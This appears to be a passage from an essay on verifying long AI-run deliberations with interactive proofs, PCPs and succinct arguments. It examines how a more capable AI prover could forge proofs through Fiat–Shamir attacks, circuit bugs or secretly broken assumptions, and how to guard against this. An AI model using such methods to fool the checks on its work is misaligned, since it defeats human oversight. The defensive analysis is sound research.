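Now suppose a prover claims that the sum is 11. If it sent the correct polynomial, 2x² + 2x + 3, the verifier would reject, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover instead sends 2x² + 3x + 3, whose values 3 and 8 add up to 11. This polynomial agrees with the correct one only at x = 0. The verifier picks x = 5, where the prover's polynomial gives 68 and the correct one gives 63, so the prover has to defend another false sum. It sends 18y + 25, whose values 25 and 43 add up to 68. At y = 20 this gives 94 instead of 91. The prover then sends 88z + 3, whose values 3 and 91 add up to 94, and at z = 7 this gives 37. The verifier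 computes g(5, 20, 7), gets 16, and rejects.

A cheating prover goes undetected only if, in some round, the random choice is a point where a false polynomial agrees with the correct one. There are at most two such points in the first round, where the degree is 2, and at most one in each other round, so the soundness error is at most 4/97. In general, with v variables of degree at most d each, the error is at most vd/|F|. For a sum of about a trillion terms, with 40 variables of degree 2 over the field of 2^61 − 1 elements, the error is less than one in 10^16.

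The prover did not have to commit to anything in advance. Walfish and Blumberg compare this kind of protocol to a lawyer questioning a witness, where each answer limits what the witness can say next. In the last step, the verifier has to evaluate g, which is easy when g is a formula with three terms. But when g encodes the trace of a deliberation, the verifier would need to know the trace to evaluate it.

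### The GKR protocol

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the full version of a protocol first presented in 2008 and usually called GKR, after their initials. The last step of sumcheck requires a value the verifier doesn't have. In GKR, the prover justifies that value with another sumcheck, one stage earlier in the computation, and this repeats until only the input remains.

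GKR treats the program as a circuit of addition and multiplication gates arranged in layers. Each gate takes its two inputs from the layer below. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is its number of layers. The protocol encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial in several variables, called the layer's *low-degree extension*. A layer with a million gates needs 20 variables, since 20 binary digits are enough to number the gates. The polynomial can have degree 1 in each variable, so its total degree is at most 20, compared with up to 999,999 for a polynomial in one variable.

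A small circuit illustrates the descent. It computes 3·10 + 4·17 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. The bottom layer holds the four inputs, the middle layer the products 30 and 68, and the top layer their sum.

1. The prover claims that the output is 1. It sends the line W(t) = 30 + 38t, which encodes the middle layer because W(0) = 30 and W(1) = 68. The verifier checks that these two values add up to 1 modulo 97 and picks t = 6. The claim is now that W(6) is 258, or 64.
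2. A polynomial V(g, b) encodes the inputs: V(0,0) = 3, V(0,1) = 10, V(1,0) = 4 and V(1,1) = 17. Gate g in the middle layer multiplies V(g,0) by V(g,1), and W(6) equals −5 times the value of gate 0 plus 6 times the value of gate 1. This is a sum over g, so one round of sumcheck applies. The prover sends (11g − 5)·V(g,0)·V(g,1) as a polynomial in g. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 64, and picks g = 2, where it equals 3.
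3. The prover states that V(2,0) = 5 and V(2,1) = 24. The verifier confirms that 17 × 5 × 24 leaves 3. Following two values down from every layer would double the work each time, so the prover sends the line through them, 5 + 19b. The verifier picks b = 9 and is left with one claim, that V(2,9) is 176, or 79.
4. V encodes only the inputs, which the verifier has. It computes V(2,9), gets 79 and accepts.

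In a larger circuit, the same relation connects layer i to the layer below it:

> Wᵢ(z) = Σ β(z,g) · [add(g,k,l) · (Wᵢ₊₁(k) + Wᵢ₊₁(l)) + mult(g,k,l) · Wᵢ₊₁(k) · Wᵢ₊₁(l)]

The sum runs over every gate g in layer i and every pair of gates k and l in the layer below. The function add(g,k,l) is 1 if g adds the outputs of k and l, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. The weights β(z,g) express the encoding's value at a point z in terms of the gate values. A verifier who had to read the whole wiring diagram would save no work, so the protocol requires circuits with a short description, such as one block repeated many times. Even then, the verifier may need the prover to supply information about the wiring and prove that it is correct.

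GKR is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The honest prover's work is polynomial in the circuit's size. The verifier's work is roughly the sum of the input length and the circuit's depth, multiplied by factors that grow only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the soundness error by at most a constant times D log S / |F|, where D is the circuit's depth, S is its size and |F| is the size of the field, so a large enough field makes the error negligible.

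### Long conversations make deep circuits

GKR saves work when a computation is wide, with many operations running in parallel. Each step of the toy program is a multiplication followed by an addition, so a million steps make a circuit of two million layers with only one useful gate in each, which is as narrow as a computation can be. The verifier would have to run part of the protocol for every layer, which takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

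Ten simulated brains update billions of neurons at the same moment, and GKR handles all these simultaneous updates in a few layers. But a discussion is also a chain of events in which each event depends on earlier ones, since nobody can reply to a remark before hearing it. The verifier's work grows with the length of this chain, so checking a thousand-year discussion would take about a thousand times as long as checking one year of it.

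The panel of language models takes about 10^15 operations to produce its 21 statements of 1,000 tokens each. If the longest chain of dependent operations behind each token is 10,000, the circuit has about 2 × 10^8 layers, and GKR needs on the order of 10^10 short exchanges. This reduces the verifier's work by several orders of magnitude, but the saving comes from the width of the models, so a panel that produces ten times as many tokens takes ten times as long to check.

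HCH does better if each copy writes all its questions at once. The tree with ten questions per copy and a depth limit of 8 contains about 12,700 years of thought, but its longest chain then runs through only nine copies and takes nine hours. If copies wait for each answer before choosing the next question, all 12,700 years form one chain. The version that suits GKR therefore excludes follow-up questions, which are a good part of what makes consultation useful.

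### Deliberations that need a lot of memory

In other protocols, the verifier's work depends on the memory S that a computation uses instead of its depth. The oldest result of this kind is the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir established in the early 1990s. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier by exchanging messages with it, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The verifier's work is polynomial in S and the input length, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps.

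This short check requires much more work from the prover. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a computation using S bits of memory, the prover's work in the original protocol is 2^O(S log S), which GKR reduced to 2^O(S). With only 1,000 bits of memory, 2^S is already about 10^301, so no AI could produce such a proof for any useful deliberation.

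Reingold and colleagues, who first presented their protocol in 2016, reduced the prover's work to polynomial time for computations that use limited memory. They cut the computation into k segments, and the prover reports the memory contents at every cut. This replaces one long claim with k shorter ones of the form "starting from this state, the program reaches that state". Checking every segment separately saves no work, and checking only a few would probably miss a single false segment. They therefore use a batch protocol to verify all k claims together, with much less than k times the work of verifying one. They apply it repeatedly to build proofs for long computations out of proofs for short ones. For a computation that takes polynomial time on an input of length n and uses memory S, the verifier's work is about n + poly(S) · n^δ, where δ is a positive constant that can be as small as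 the designer likes. The number of rounds does not grow with n.

The protocol of Chen, Hong and colleagues, from June 2026, is simpler and covers much longer computations. Its prover sends checksums of the intermediate states, short summaries built from an error-correcting code. A lying prover then has two possibilities. If the checksums fit only records that differ from the true one in many places, a small random sample of places is likely to expose the lie. If they fit some record that differs from the true one in only a few places, they fit just one such record, and the prover has in effect committed to it. That record must contain a false segment, which the protocol finds by cutting the segments up again in the same way. For a run of T steps, the prover's work is polynomial in S and T, and the verifier's is about

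> 2^O(√log T) · S²,

apart from smaller factors. The length of the run hardly matters here. For 10^30 steps, √log T is about 10, and the factor is 2 raised to some constant multiple of 10.

The S² factor makes the check too slow. Ten simulated brains with 86 billion neurons each need 8.6 × 10^11 bits of memory if every neuron is merely on or off. The square of that is about 7 × 10^23, and a laptop that performs 10^11 operations per second would need more than 200,000 years for that many operations, before counting the other factors. The check is also too slow for the small panel. A large language model working on a conversation of 21,000 tokens has on the order of a billion bits in working memory, and the square of that, 10^18, is a thousand times the number of operations needed to run the panel again.

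A better protocol might lower the exponent, but it cannot remove the dependence on memory. Reingold and colleagues point out that if an interactive proof keeps the communication and the verifier's work below some bound B, then a computer can solve the problem directly with memory polynomial in B. A deliberation that needs a huge memory therefore has no interactive proof with a tiny verifier. To use these protocols, the designers of the deliberation would have to limit how much the participants remember, for example by letting each generation leave only a short note for the next.

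Private inputs, such as the volunteers' brain scans, raise a similar difficulty. ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardize zero-knowledge proofs, notes strong evidence that interactive proofs for the existence of suitable hidden data cannot, in general, be much shorter than the data.

### Deliberations that consult living people

All of these protocols assume that P and x determine every step. A designer might prefer a simulation that sometimes asks living people a question or looks something up on the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) models such a source as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system covers every computation with an oracle. If the output can depend on any single answer, the verifier has to recheck all of them.

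Their own protocols cover *robust* computations, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers change, so the verifier needs to repeat only a sample of the questions. In the version that is sound against any prover, the sample size grows with d/ε, where d is the number of successive stages of questions, and the questions in each stage can depend on earlier answers. If a deliberation asks a million questions all at once and tolerates 1% wrong answers, the verifier repeats on the order of a hundred, times a factor that depends on the desired soundness error. If every question instead depends on the answer before it, d is a million and the formula gives 100 million repeats, far more than the number of questions in the deliberation. A version that is sound only against provers with limited computing power needs about 1/ε repeats in both cases.

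Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and an outcome that a few mistakes could reverse does not mean much. This is a good reason to design deliberations to be robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. It is less clear that a free conversation can be robust, because a single remark may change its direction. A person asked the same moral question twice may also give different answers, whereas an oracle always gives the same one.

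### Proofs that the prover can no longer change

If the verifier can consult a proof that is already written down, the computation's depth and memory use no longer matter. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy showed in 1991 that a prover can encode the record of any computation so that the checking time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the running time, provided that the input also comes in an error-correcting code. They wrote that one reliable PC can monitor many supercomputers in this way.

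Such an encoding is a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP). A table of A and Q at all 97 points is a small PCP for the toy trace, once the verifier adds a *low-degree test*, which reads a few related entries and rejects tables that are far from any polynomial of the permitted degree. The PCP theorem, which Arora, Lund, Motwani, Safra, Sudan and Szegedy completed in the 1990s, shows that the number of bits the verifier reads need not grow with the length of the proof. Walfish and Blumberg write that, with later refinements, three randomly chosen bits are enough for one check. A false proof has a substantial chance of passing one check, but the verifier can run 80 independent checks by reading only 240 bits.

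The check works only if the prover fixes the whole proof string before learning which three bits the verifier will read. An AI that keeps the string on its own computers and answers questions about it can make up each answer after seeing the question.

Someone other than the AI would therefore have to hold the string, which is longer than the computation it proves. At one bit per step, the string for a run of 10^20 steps would fill more than 600,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The custodian would only have to prevent changes to the string, without understanding the deliberation or repeating any of it. Several rival governments could each keep a copy and compare the few bits that a verifier requests. This requires much less trust than relying on the AI, but receiving and storing the string takes at least as many operations as the run had steps.

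A verifier can also keep a prover's answers consistent by questioning two provers separately. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, which means that a polynomial-time verifier can check any statement in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, by questioning several provers that cannot communicate, and two provers are enough. Roughly, the verifier asks one prover for several values of an encoded trace and asks the other for just one of them. The second prover cannot tell which group its question belongs to, so it cannot match values invented for that group. The provers can reliably agree only if both answer from the same fixed encoding.

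The two provers could be copies of one AI and may agree on any plan beforehand, but they must not communicate after the questions begin. Two sites 3,000 kilometers apart cannot signal each other in less than 10 milliseconds, so a verifier with trusted staff at both could insist on answers within that time. The provers would then have to look up values in a gigantic table just as quickly. Isolating them with walls and severed cables would be less demanding for an honest prover, but people would have to be sure that an AI far more capable than they are had found no way around these barriers.

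In the table below, n is the length of the input and D is the depth of the circuit.

| Proof system | Prover's work | Verifier's work | Main difficulty for a long deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE, original protocol | 2^O(S log S) | Polynomial in S and n | No prover could finish |
| GKR | Polynomial in circuit size | About n + D, times logarithmic factors | D grows with the length of the conversation |
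| Reingold and colleagues | Polynomial in n, for runs of polynomial length | About n + poly(S) · n^δ | S is large |
| Chen, Hong and colleagues | Polynomial in S and T | About 2^O(√log T) · S² | S is large |
| PCP | Polynomial in T | Polynomial in log T, once the input is encoded | Someone else must store a string longer than the run |
| Two provers | Polynomial in T | Polynomial in log T, once the input is encoded | The provers must not communicate |

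An AI could also keep the PCP on its own machines if it first published a short hash that committed it to every symbol. The result would be an argument, which is sound only if the AI cannot break the hash function.

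## Succinct arguments and the assumptions behind them

The short hash that would let the AI keep the proof string on its own machines is the root of a *Merkle tree*. The tree applies a hash function repeatedly until a single digest, typically 256 bits long, depends on every symbol in the string. For a string of four numbers, 3, 10, 4 and 17, the root is

> H( H(H(3), H(10)), H(H(4), H(17)) )

The AI publishes the root. If the laptop requests the third number, the AI sends 4 and the digests H(17) and H(H(3), H(10)). The laptop hashes 4, combines the result with those digests and checks that the final digest matches the published root. To send 5 instead and still pass this check, the AI would need a *collision*, meaning two inputs with the same digest, somewhere on the path from that number to the root.

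In 1992 Joe Kilian used this to turn a PCP into a short conversation:

1. The laptop picks a hash function at random from a large family, so that the AI cannot have prepared a collision in advance.
2. The AI writes out the PCP and sends the root.
3. The laptop sends the random positions it wants to read.
4. The AI opens those positions. The laptop checks the hashes, and then checks the symbols as it would in any PCP.

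For a run of 10^20 steps, at one bit per step, the tree has 67 levels, so opening one position takes 67 digests of 32 bytes each, or about 2.1 kilobytes. Opening the 240 bits needed for 80 checks takes about half a megabyte, instead of 600,000 hard drives of data.

This is sound because a cheating AI that succeeds could be used to find collisions, which should be infeasible. To find one, we restart the AI many times from just after it has sent the root, with different questions each time. If its answers were all consistent, they would form a single fixed string, and a fixed string for a false statement fails most PCP checks. To succeed, the AI must therefore open some position in two different ways, and those two openings contain a collision.

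### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had found a way to remove the conversation in 1986. The prover computes the verifier's questions itself, by hashing everything sent so far:

> questions = H(P, x, y, T, root)

The AI cannot choose the root to suit the questions, because changing the root changes the questions. Silvio Micali applied this idea to Kilian's protocol in the 1990s and called the resulting non-interactive arguments *computationally sound proofs*.

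Removing the live verifier gives a cheating AI more attempts. A live verifier sends it one set of questions, but when the questions come from a hash, the AI can change one symbol of a false proof, compute the new root and questions, and repeat until the false proof passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, then q attempts succeed with probability up to about qε. Suppose the AI can compute 10^21 hashes per second, about the rate of the whole Bitcoin network in 2025, and each attempt takes roughly 70 hashes. With 80 checks, which give an error of 2^−80, the search would take about a day. With 128 checks, it would take hundreds of billions of years, and the proof would grow to about 800 kilobytes.

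The usual security analysis treats H as a *random oracle*, a random function that everyone can query but nobody can describe. But real hash functions are short public programs. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, Matthew Green warns that such ideal models can inspire confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

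### Three families of commitments

In practical systems, the prover usually commits to polynomials, such as A and Q in the toy trace, and then reveals their values at a random point r, rather than using the PCPs of the 1990s. The families of systems differ in how the prover commits to the polynomials.

**Elliptic curves** give the shortest proofs. A computer can add points on an elliptic curve and multiply them by whole numbers, and on a well-chosen curve nobody should be able to recover a number k from the points G and k·G. In a popular scheme by Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, the commitment to A is the single point A(τ)·G, where τ is a number that nobody is supposed to know. To show that A(r) = v, the prover divides the polynomial A(X) − v by X − r, which leaves no remainder only if v is the right value. Someone who knows τ can cheat by dividing numbers instead of polynomials, since (A(τ)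 − v)/(τ − r) exists for every v.

The scheme therefore needs a *trusted setup*, in which people generate τ, publish the curve points that provers need, and destroy τ. Many people can each contribute part of τ, so the setup is secure if at least one of them is honest. According to EVM Threat Models' *Precompile Summary*, 141,416 participants contributed to the Ethereum blockchain's setup. An AI that had corrupted every participant, or had worked out τ, could forge a proof that the ten people had reached any conclusion it chose.

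**Hash functions** need no secret setup. The prover puts the values of A in a Merkle tree and uses a low-degree test to show that they come from a polynomial of the permitted degree. FRI, the best-known such test, repeatedly folds a polynomial in half. For example, 1 + 2t + 3t² + 4t³ has an even part, 1 + 3t², and an odd part, t(2 + 4t²). Writing s for t², if the verifier picks the random number 5, the prover commits to (1 + 3s) + 5(2 + 4s) = 11 + 23s. A polynomial of degree one million shrinks to a constant in about 20 rounds, and the verifier spot-checks that each fold matches the one before.

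**Lattices** are a middle option. The prover writes the data as a vector s of small numbers and publishes M·s modulo q, where M is a public matrix with fewer rows than columns. Two different short vectors with the same result would give a short nonzero solution to M·z = 0 modulo q, which should be hard to find. Most of the efficient schemes use *structured* lattices, in which a few numbers determine the whole matrix.

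| Family | What the prover must be unable to do | Typical proof size | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves with pairings | Recover k from G and k·G, or solve related problems | A few hundred bytes to a few kilobytes | Usually |
| Hash functions | Find collisions or exploit the hash that picks the questions | Tens of kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes | No |
| Lattices | Find short vectors in large lattices | Tens of kilobytes and up | Usually not |

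A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the elliptic-curve family entirely. Quantum computers would give only a limited speedup in attacks on hash functions. Lattices are popular in large part because researchers believe they resist quantum attacks too.

### One proof for a thousand years

Proving a thousand-year deliberation in one piece would require the AI to store the whole trace and encode it at the end. Leslie Valiant's *incrementally verifiable computation*, from 2008, avoids this through recursion. The AI saves a checkpoint after each simulated year and hashes it to a digest. Write h₀ for the digest of the starting state and hₖ for the digest after year k. The proof for year k establishes this:

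> P goes from a state with digest hₖ₋₁ to a state with digest hₖ in one year, and the prover has a valid proof that P went from h₀ to hₖ₋₁ in k − 1 years.

The computation to be proved now includes the program that checks proofs. Because the proofs are succinct, this adds only a small, fixed amount of work per year. Once the AI has the proof for year 400, it can delete the one for year 399 and most of the trace. The laptop receives only the proof for year 1,000 and checks that the final state contains y.

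Checking a proof mostly means computing hashes, and ordinary hash functions are awkward to express as polynomial equations. Many designers therefore use hash functions built from simple field arithmetic, such as Poseidon, which cryptographers have had less time to attack. Solberg (2026) used the conventional function BLAKE3 throughout *Sable*, a hash-based proof system for language models, accepting larger circuits to avoid the extra assumption that a newer hash function is secure.

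Recursion also makes soundness harder to prove. The analysis must show that the prover possesses a valid proof for the previous years, not just that one exists, because false statements can have valid arguments too. It does this by extracting the proof from the prover, and it must repeat the extraction a thousand times in a row to reach year 1. If each extraction doubles the work, the total grows by a factor of 2^1000, and the theorem no longer rules out any realistic attack. The AI can shorten the chain by proving the years separately and merging the proofs in pairs to form a tree. For 1,024 years the tree has ten levels, which reduces the factor to 2^10. Researchers know of no attack that exploits a long chain, but the tree has a much better guarantee and lets many machines prove different years at once.

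*Folding schemes* make each link cheaper. The approach became popular with Nova, which Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla introduced in 2021. Instead of checking a full proof every year, the prover merges two claims into one of the same size. The toy program replaced s with t = s² + 1 modulo 97. A relaxed version of that rule has a scale u and an error term e:

> u·t − s² − u² = e

A correct step has u = 1 and e = 0. To fold the steps 3 → 10 and 10 → 4, the prover commits to both and to a cross term, 10 + 4 − 2·3·10 − 2 = −48. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5. The prover adds five times the second step to the first, which gives s = 53, t = 30 and u = 6, and sets e to 5 × (−48) = −240. The left side of the folded equation is 180 − 2809 − 36 = −2665, which equals −240 modulo 97 because both reduce to 51. If either original step were wrong, the folded equation would hold for at most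 2 of the 97 possible random numbers.

The AI can fold every year into one running claim and produce a single ordinary proof at the end. In Nova and most of its successors, the commitments must be additive, so that adding the commitment to 3 and five times the commitment to 10 gives a commitment to 53. Elliptic-curve and lattice commitments have this property, but Merkle roots do not, so hash-based versions need more complicated methods.

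### What zero knowledge hides, and from whom

A short proof can still leak information about the trace, because every opened position shows the verifier some values computed from it. These values accumulate across proofs, and Solberg estimates that Sable, which is not zero-knowledge, would reveal a company's secret model weights after about 20,000 proofs. If x contained brain scans, the same kind of leak would expose the volunteers.

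The usual remedy is to mix in randomness that leaves the trace intact. In the toy example, the prover can replace A(t) with

> A(t) + t(t−1)(t−2)(t−3)(t−4) · R(t),

where R is a random polynomial. The added term is zero at the five points that hold the trace, so the equations still hold there. Everywhere else the values are random, and if R has enough coefficients, a few of them reveal nothing. (The leaves of the Merkle tree need random padding too, or someone could guess a small value and confirm it by hashing.) This can be cheap. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes VEIL, a tool from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs for about 3% more proving work.

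With a zero-knowledge proof, the volunteers' copies could speak candidly for a thousand years, try out repugnant positions and change their minds, knowing that only y would become public.

Secrecy has to last far longer than soundness. A forged proof is most dangerous when people are deciding whether to accept it, but a brain scan stays sensitive for as long as the volunteer or their family cares. Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) describes "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which an adversary records encrypted messages and waits decades for a way to read them. An adversary could do the same with archived proofs if their secrecy depends on a computational problem that may become easy. *Statistical* zero knowledge avoids this because the proof contains almost no information about the secret, however powerful the computer that examines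 it.

This privacy prevents the public from seeing what went wrong inside the deliberation. A reader of the transcripts might notice that the ten misunderstood the question in year 3, that one of them bullied the rest, or that a bug in P made everyone forget each Tuesday. The AI can prove more about the hidden run, such as that all ten spoke every year and that none asked to stop, but only facts that someone thought to ask about and managed to define. Auditors could read the transcripts in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditors. For a decision of this size, it would probably be better to recruit participants who agree to publish everything except their raw scans, and to use zero-knowledge proofs only for those.

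### A program that outwits the hash

None of the constructions so far takes into account a prover that is much better at cryptography than its designers. Human researchers have found that one standard construction was weaker than its users had assumed. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on the Fiat–Shamir version of a popular argument based on GKR. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on protocols contrived to fail.

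In this argument, the prover commits to a hidden input and then runs GKR on the circuit that processes it. The first random question asks for the value of the output layer's encoding at a random point. The attack uses a circuit that contains the hash function. It goes like this:

1. The circuit takes the hidden input, computes the commitment to it, and hashes that to get the first question before the protocol asks it. Suppose the question is t = 6.
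2. The circuit outputs two numbers chosen to suit this question, 6 and 5. The line that encodes them is 6 − t.
3. The prover falsely claims that the outputs are 0 and 0, which the zero line encodes.
4. The two lines meet at exactly one point, t = 6, where both are zero. The false claim passes, and the prover can answer every later question honestly.

With truly random questions, a prover would have only a tiny chance of hitting that point in a large field. Khovratovich and colleagues show that the attack works whichever hash function the designers choose. They also extend it to any circuit and any desired output by building a second circuit that computes the same function and has an accepted proof of that output, whether or not the output is correct.

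Bruce Schneier calls the paper exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived (Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*). His view is reasonable for a payment system, whose engineers don't want to sabotage their own circuit. It is less reassuring for a deliberation, because P might be millions of lines long and the AI might have helped to write it. Testing P would not reveal the sabotage, because the sabotaged version gives the right answer on every input.

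We can't guard against this by choosing a hash function too complicated for the circuit to compute, because the program simulates brains for a thousand years and recursion requires the circuit to compute the hash. The Python interpreter in the cut-down version of Christiano's proposal might increase the risk, because hostile code could arrive as part of x even if P were clean. However, the published attack depends on the prover committing only to the hidden input. If the prover commits to the entire trace, as in most hash-based systems, the trace would have to contain a hash of itself, and it is hard to see how to arrange that.

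### How far from a polynomial is too far

Hash-based systems have a weakness of a different kind in their low-degree test. Designers have to decide how far from every permitted polynomial a table must be before they count on the test to catch it. Let ρ be the *rate*, the number of coefficients in the polynomial divided by the number of entries in the table. If a false table differs from every permitted polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its entries, then s random queries all miss the differences with probability

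> (1 − δ)^s.

Folding must also preserve the distance, which a *proximity gap* theorem guarantees. Unless the even and odd parts are both close to low-degree polynomials in the same places, almost every random combination of them is far from any low-degree polynomial. Mathematicians have proved such theorems for δ up to about 1 − √ρ, the Johnson bound. Many designers relied on a conjecture that they hold for δ almost up to 1 − ρ.

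If the conjecture holds, each query at ρ = 1/2 halves the error, so 100 queries reduce it to 2^−100. Under the proved bound, each query multiplies the error by about 0.71, so the same security takes 200 queries. Relying on the conjecture therefore roughly halved the largest part of the proof, which is why blockchain companies found it attractive.

In November 2025, Diamond and Gruen, and separately Crites and Stewart, showed that the conjecture is false in its strongest form, which extends to 1 − ρ. Their counterexamples lie close to that limit and did not provide a way to forge proofs in deployed systems. Weaker versions of the conjecture may still be true. Designers had used the conjecture for years before people refuted its strongest form with a few months of concentrated effort. An AI could have refuted it earlier without telling anyone, and might also know how to turn a counterexample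 into a forgery.

### Faults in the circuit and the checker

Most attackers would look for a programming mistake before trying to break the mathematics. Suppose P ends by counting votes, and the circuit accepts y if the ten votes add up to 10. Each vote v should be 0 or 1, and the circuit enforces this with the equation v(v − 1) = 0. If the programmer forgets that equation, the AI can record one vote of 10 and nine votes of 0. Every remaining equation holds, and the laptop accepts a proof that the ten were unanimous. Modular arithmetic can cause a similar error, because 3 × 40 equals 23 modulo 97. Solberg had to prove limits on every quantity in Sable so that no sum could wrap around like this.

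The code that produces the questions is just as easy to get wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a class of flaws it called Frozen Heart, in which several systems implemented Fiat–Shamir insecurely and allowed anyone to forge proofs of random statements. A typical error is to leave the statement out of the hash, which lets the prover see the questions first and then pick a statement to fit them. Sanso (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-30147* that Besu, a program for running an Ethereum node, had mishandled a check on elliptic-curve points.

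These mistakes are easy to miss because honest runs still work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) points out that an error in a single round of FRI folding silently corrupts every proof the system produces. A capable AI would need to find only one such error, and it could read the code faster than any auditor.

### Assumptions that AI has already weakened

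In 2026, AI systems began to break cryptographic assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports the company's estimates that the attack reduces the work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38 operations for the smallest version. For the next size up, the estimate drops from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still impractical. Claude found and verified the attack in about 60 hours.

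A more general result followed on November 30. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices of the kind behind the US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. For lattices built from k × k blocks of structure, each of size n, its running time is roughly

> n^(poly(k) · log n).

With k fixed, this is *quasi-polynomial*, far slower growth than cryptographers had expected. Scott Aaronson's first reaction, in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), was that these problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

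The panel of cryptographers that Anthropic briefed was less worried about actual systems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks on the same standards, and even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short for the smallest parameters. The standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising k, and the computation the algorithm needs grows steeply with k. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers and no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve soon, and it recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography with the highest security levels that each application can support. On December 3, NIST (2026), the US standards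 agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Neither assessment covers proof systems. Lattice-based arguments often use the same kind of structure with different values of n and k, so their designers will have to redo the estimates. Unstructured lattices look safer but make proofs larger and slower. Some cryptographers had already wanted to move away from structured lattices. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that no expert would still recommend *ideal* lattices, the most structured kind, as a basis for security.

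The news that week was worse for elliptic curves. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified systems to take stock of several older methods, including pairing-based cryptography, as they moved to post-quantum cryptography. The shortest proofs depend on pairing-based cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that AI companies had found an attack on 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers. Four days later, the Ethereum Foundation advised people to treat BN254, which many proof systems use, as insecure even against attackers without a quantum computer. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that one forged proof could empty Tornado Cash, a service holding about $444 million, and that such attacks are within reach of well-funded adversaries. An earlier audit, Zellic's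 *BN254 security level*, had lowered the curve's estimated security from 128 bits to about 102.

The discoveries behind the NSA's warning are still secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the government will not name the affected algorithms and that the experts who know are sworn to secrecy. The laptop's owner would face a similar problem, because the AI, or the company running it, may know that an assumption has failed while everyone who checks the proof still believes it holds.

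CIRG also mentions in a footnote that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. The refutation led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. It does not break hash functions, but much of the evidence for any cryptographic assumption is that many clever people have tried and failed to refute it, and this evidence is weaker when the prover is cleverer than those people.

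### Replies to a stronger prover

**Proven parameters** avoid relying on a conjecture about proximity gaps that could be false. Sable uses only proven bounds and reaches an error of 2^−103 in the random-oracle model, counting a computational puzzle that adds work to each forgery attempt. At 10^21 hashes per second, a forger would need about 300 years. A machine a thousand times faster would need about four months, so a deliberation with the future at stake should have a wider margin. More queries and a larger field would provide it, with a modest increase in computation.

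**Live interaction** removes the risks of Fiat–Shamir: the 2025 attack, implementations that leave something out of the hash, and the prover's chance to retry until it gets favorable questions. It can also convince more than one party at once. Suppose twelve rival governments each commit to a secret random number. The AI then publishes its Merkle root, the governments reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the questions. Any government that chose its own number at random and kept it secret can trust the result. People born later would have to believe that at least one of the twelve was honest. Recursion limits the benefit, because each proof inside the chain still gets its questions from a hash unless the governments repeat the procedure at every level.

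Using **several independent systems** removes the dependence on any one mathematical assumption. The AI could supply a hash-based proof and a lattice-based one, and the public would accept y only if both passed. CIRG similarly encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Producing both proofs takes the AI more computation than producing one. Separate teams should also write the two circuits, since an equation missing from a shared circuit would undermine both proofs. Even then, a prover that has found a new general method for solving hard problems might break both systems at once.

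**Machine-checked verifiers** remove errors in the code and in the mathematics behind it. Klaus and colleagues translated parts of two production proof systems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They used AI to complete some of the arguments, which is safe because Lean rejects any argument with a gap. Dalal's team did the same for the theory behind VEIL and found a mistake in thirty pages of dense argument, which claimed perfect zero knowledge for a protocol that achieves only statistical zero knowledge. FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system for language models, has a protocol with machine-checked soundness, but its programs have only ordinary tests.

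Lean proves the theorem that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they had in mind. Most of the human effort on VEIL went into checking the definitions. Claude, which wrote the first drafts, sometimes put "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order, or defined a malicious prover weaker than a real one. A soundness theorem about that weaker prover gives no guarantee against a real one. But the definitions are much shorter than the code, and many people can read them before the deliberation starts.

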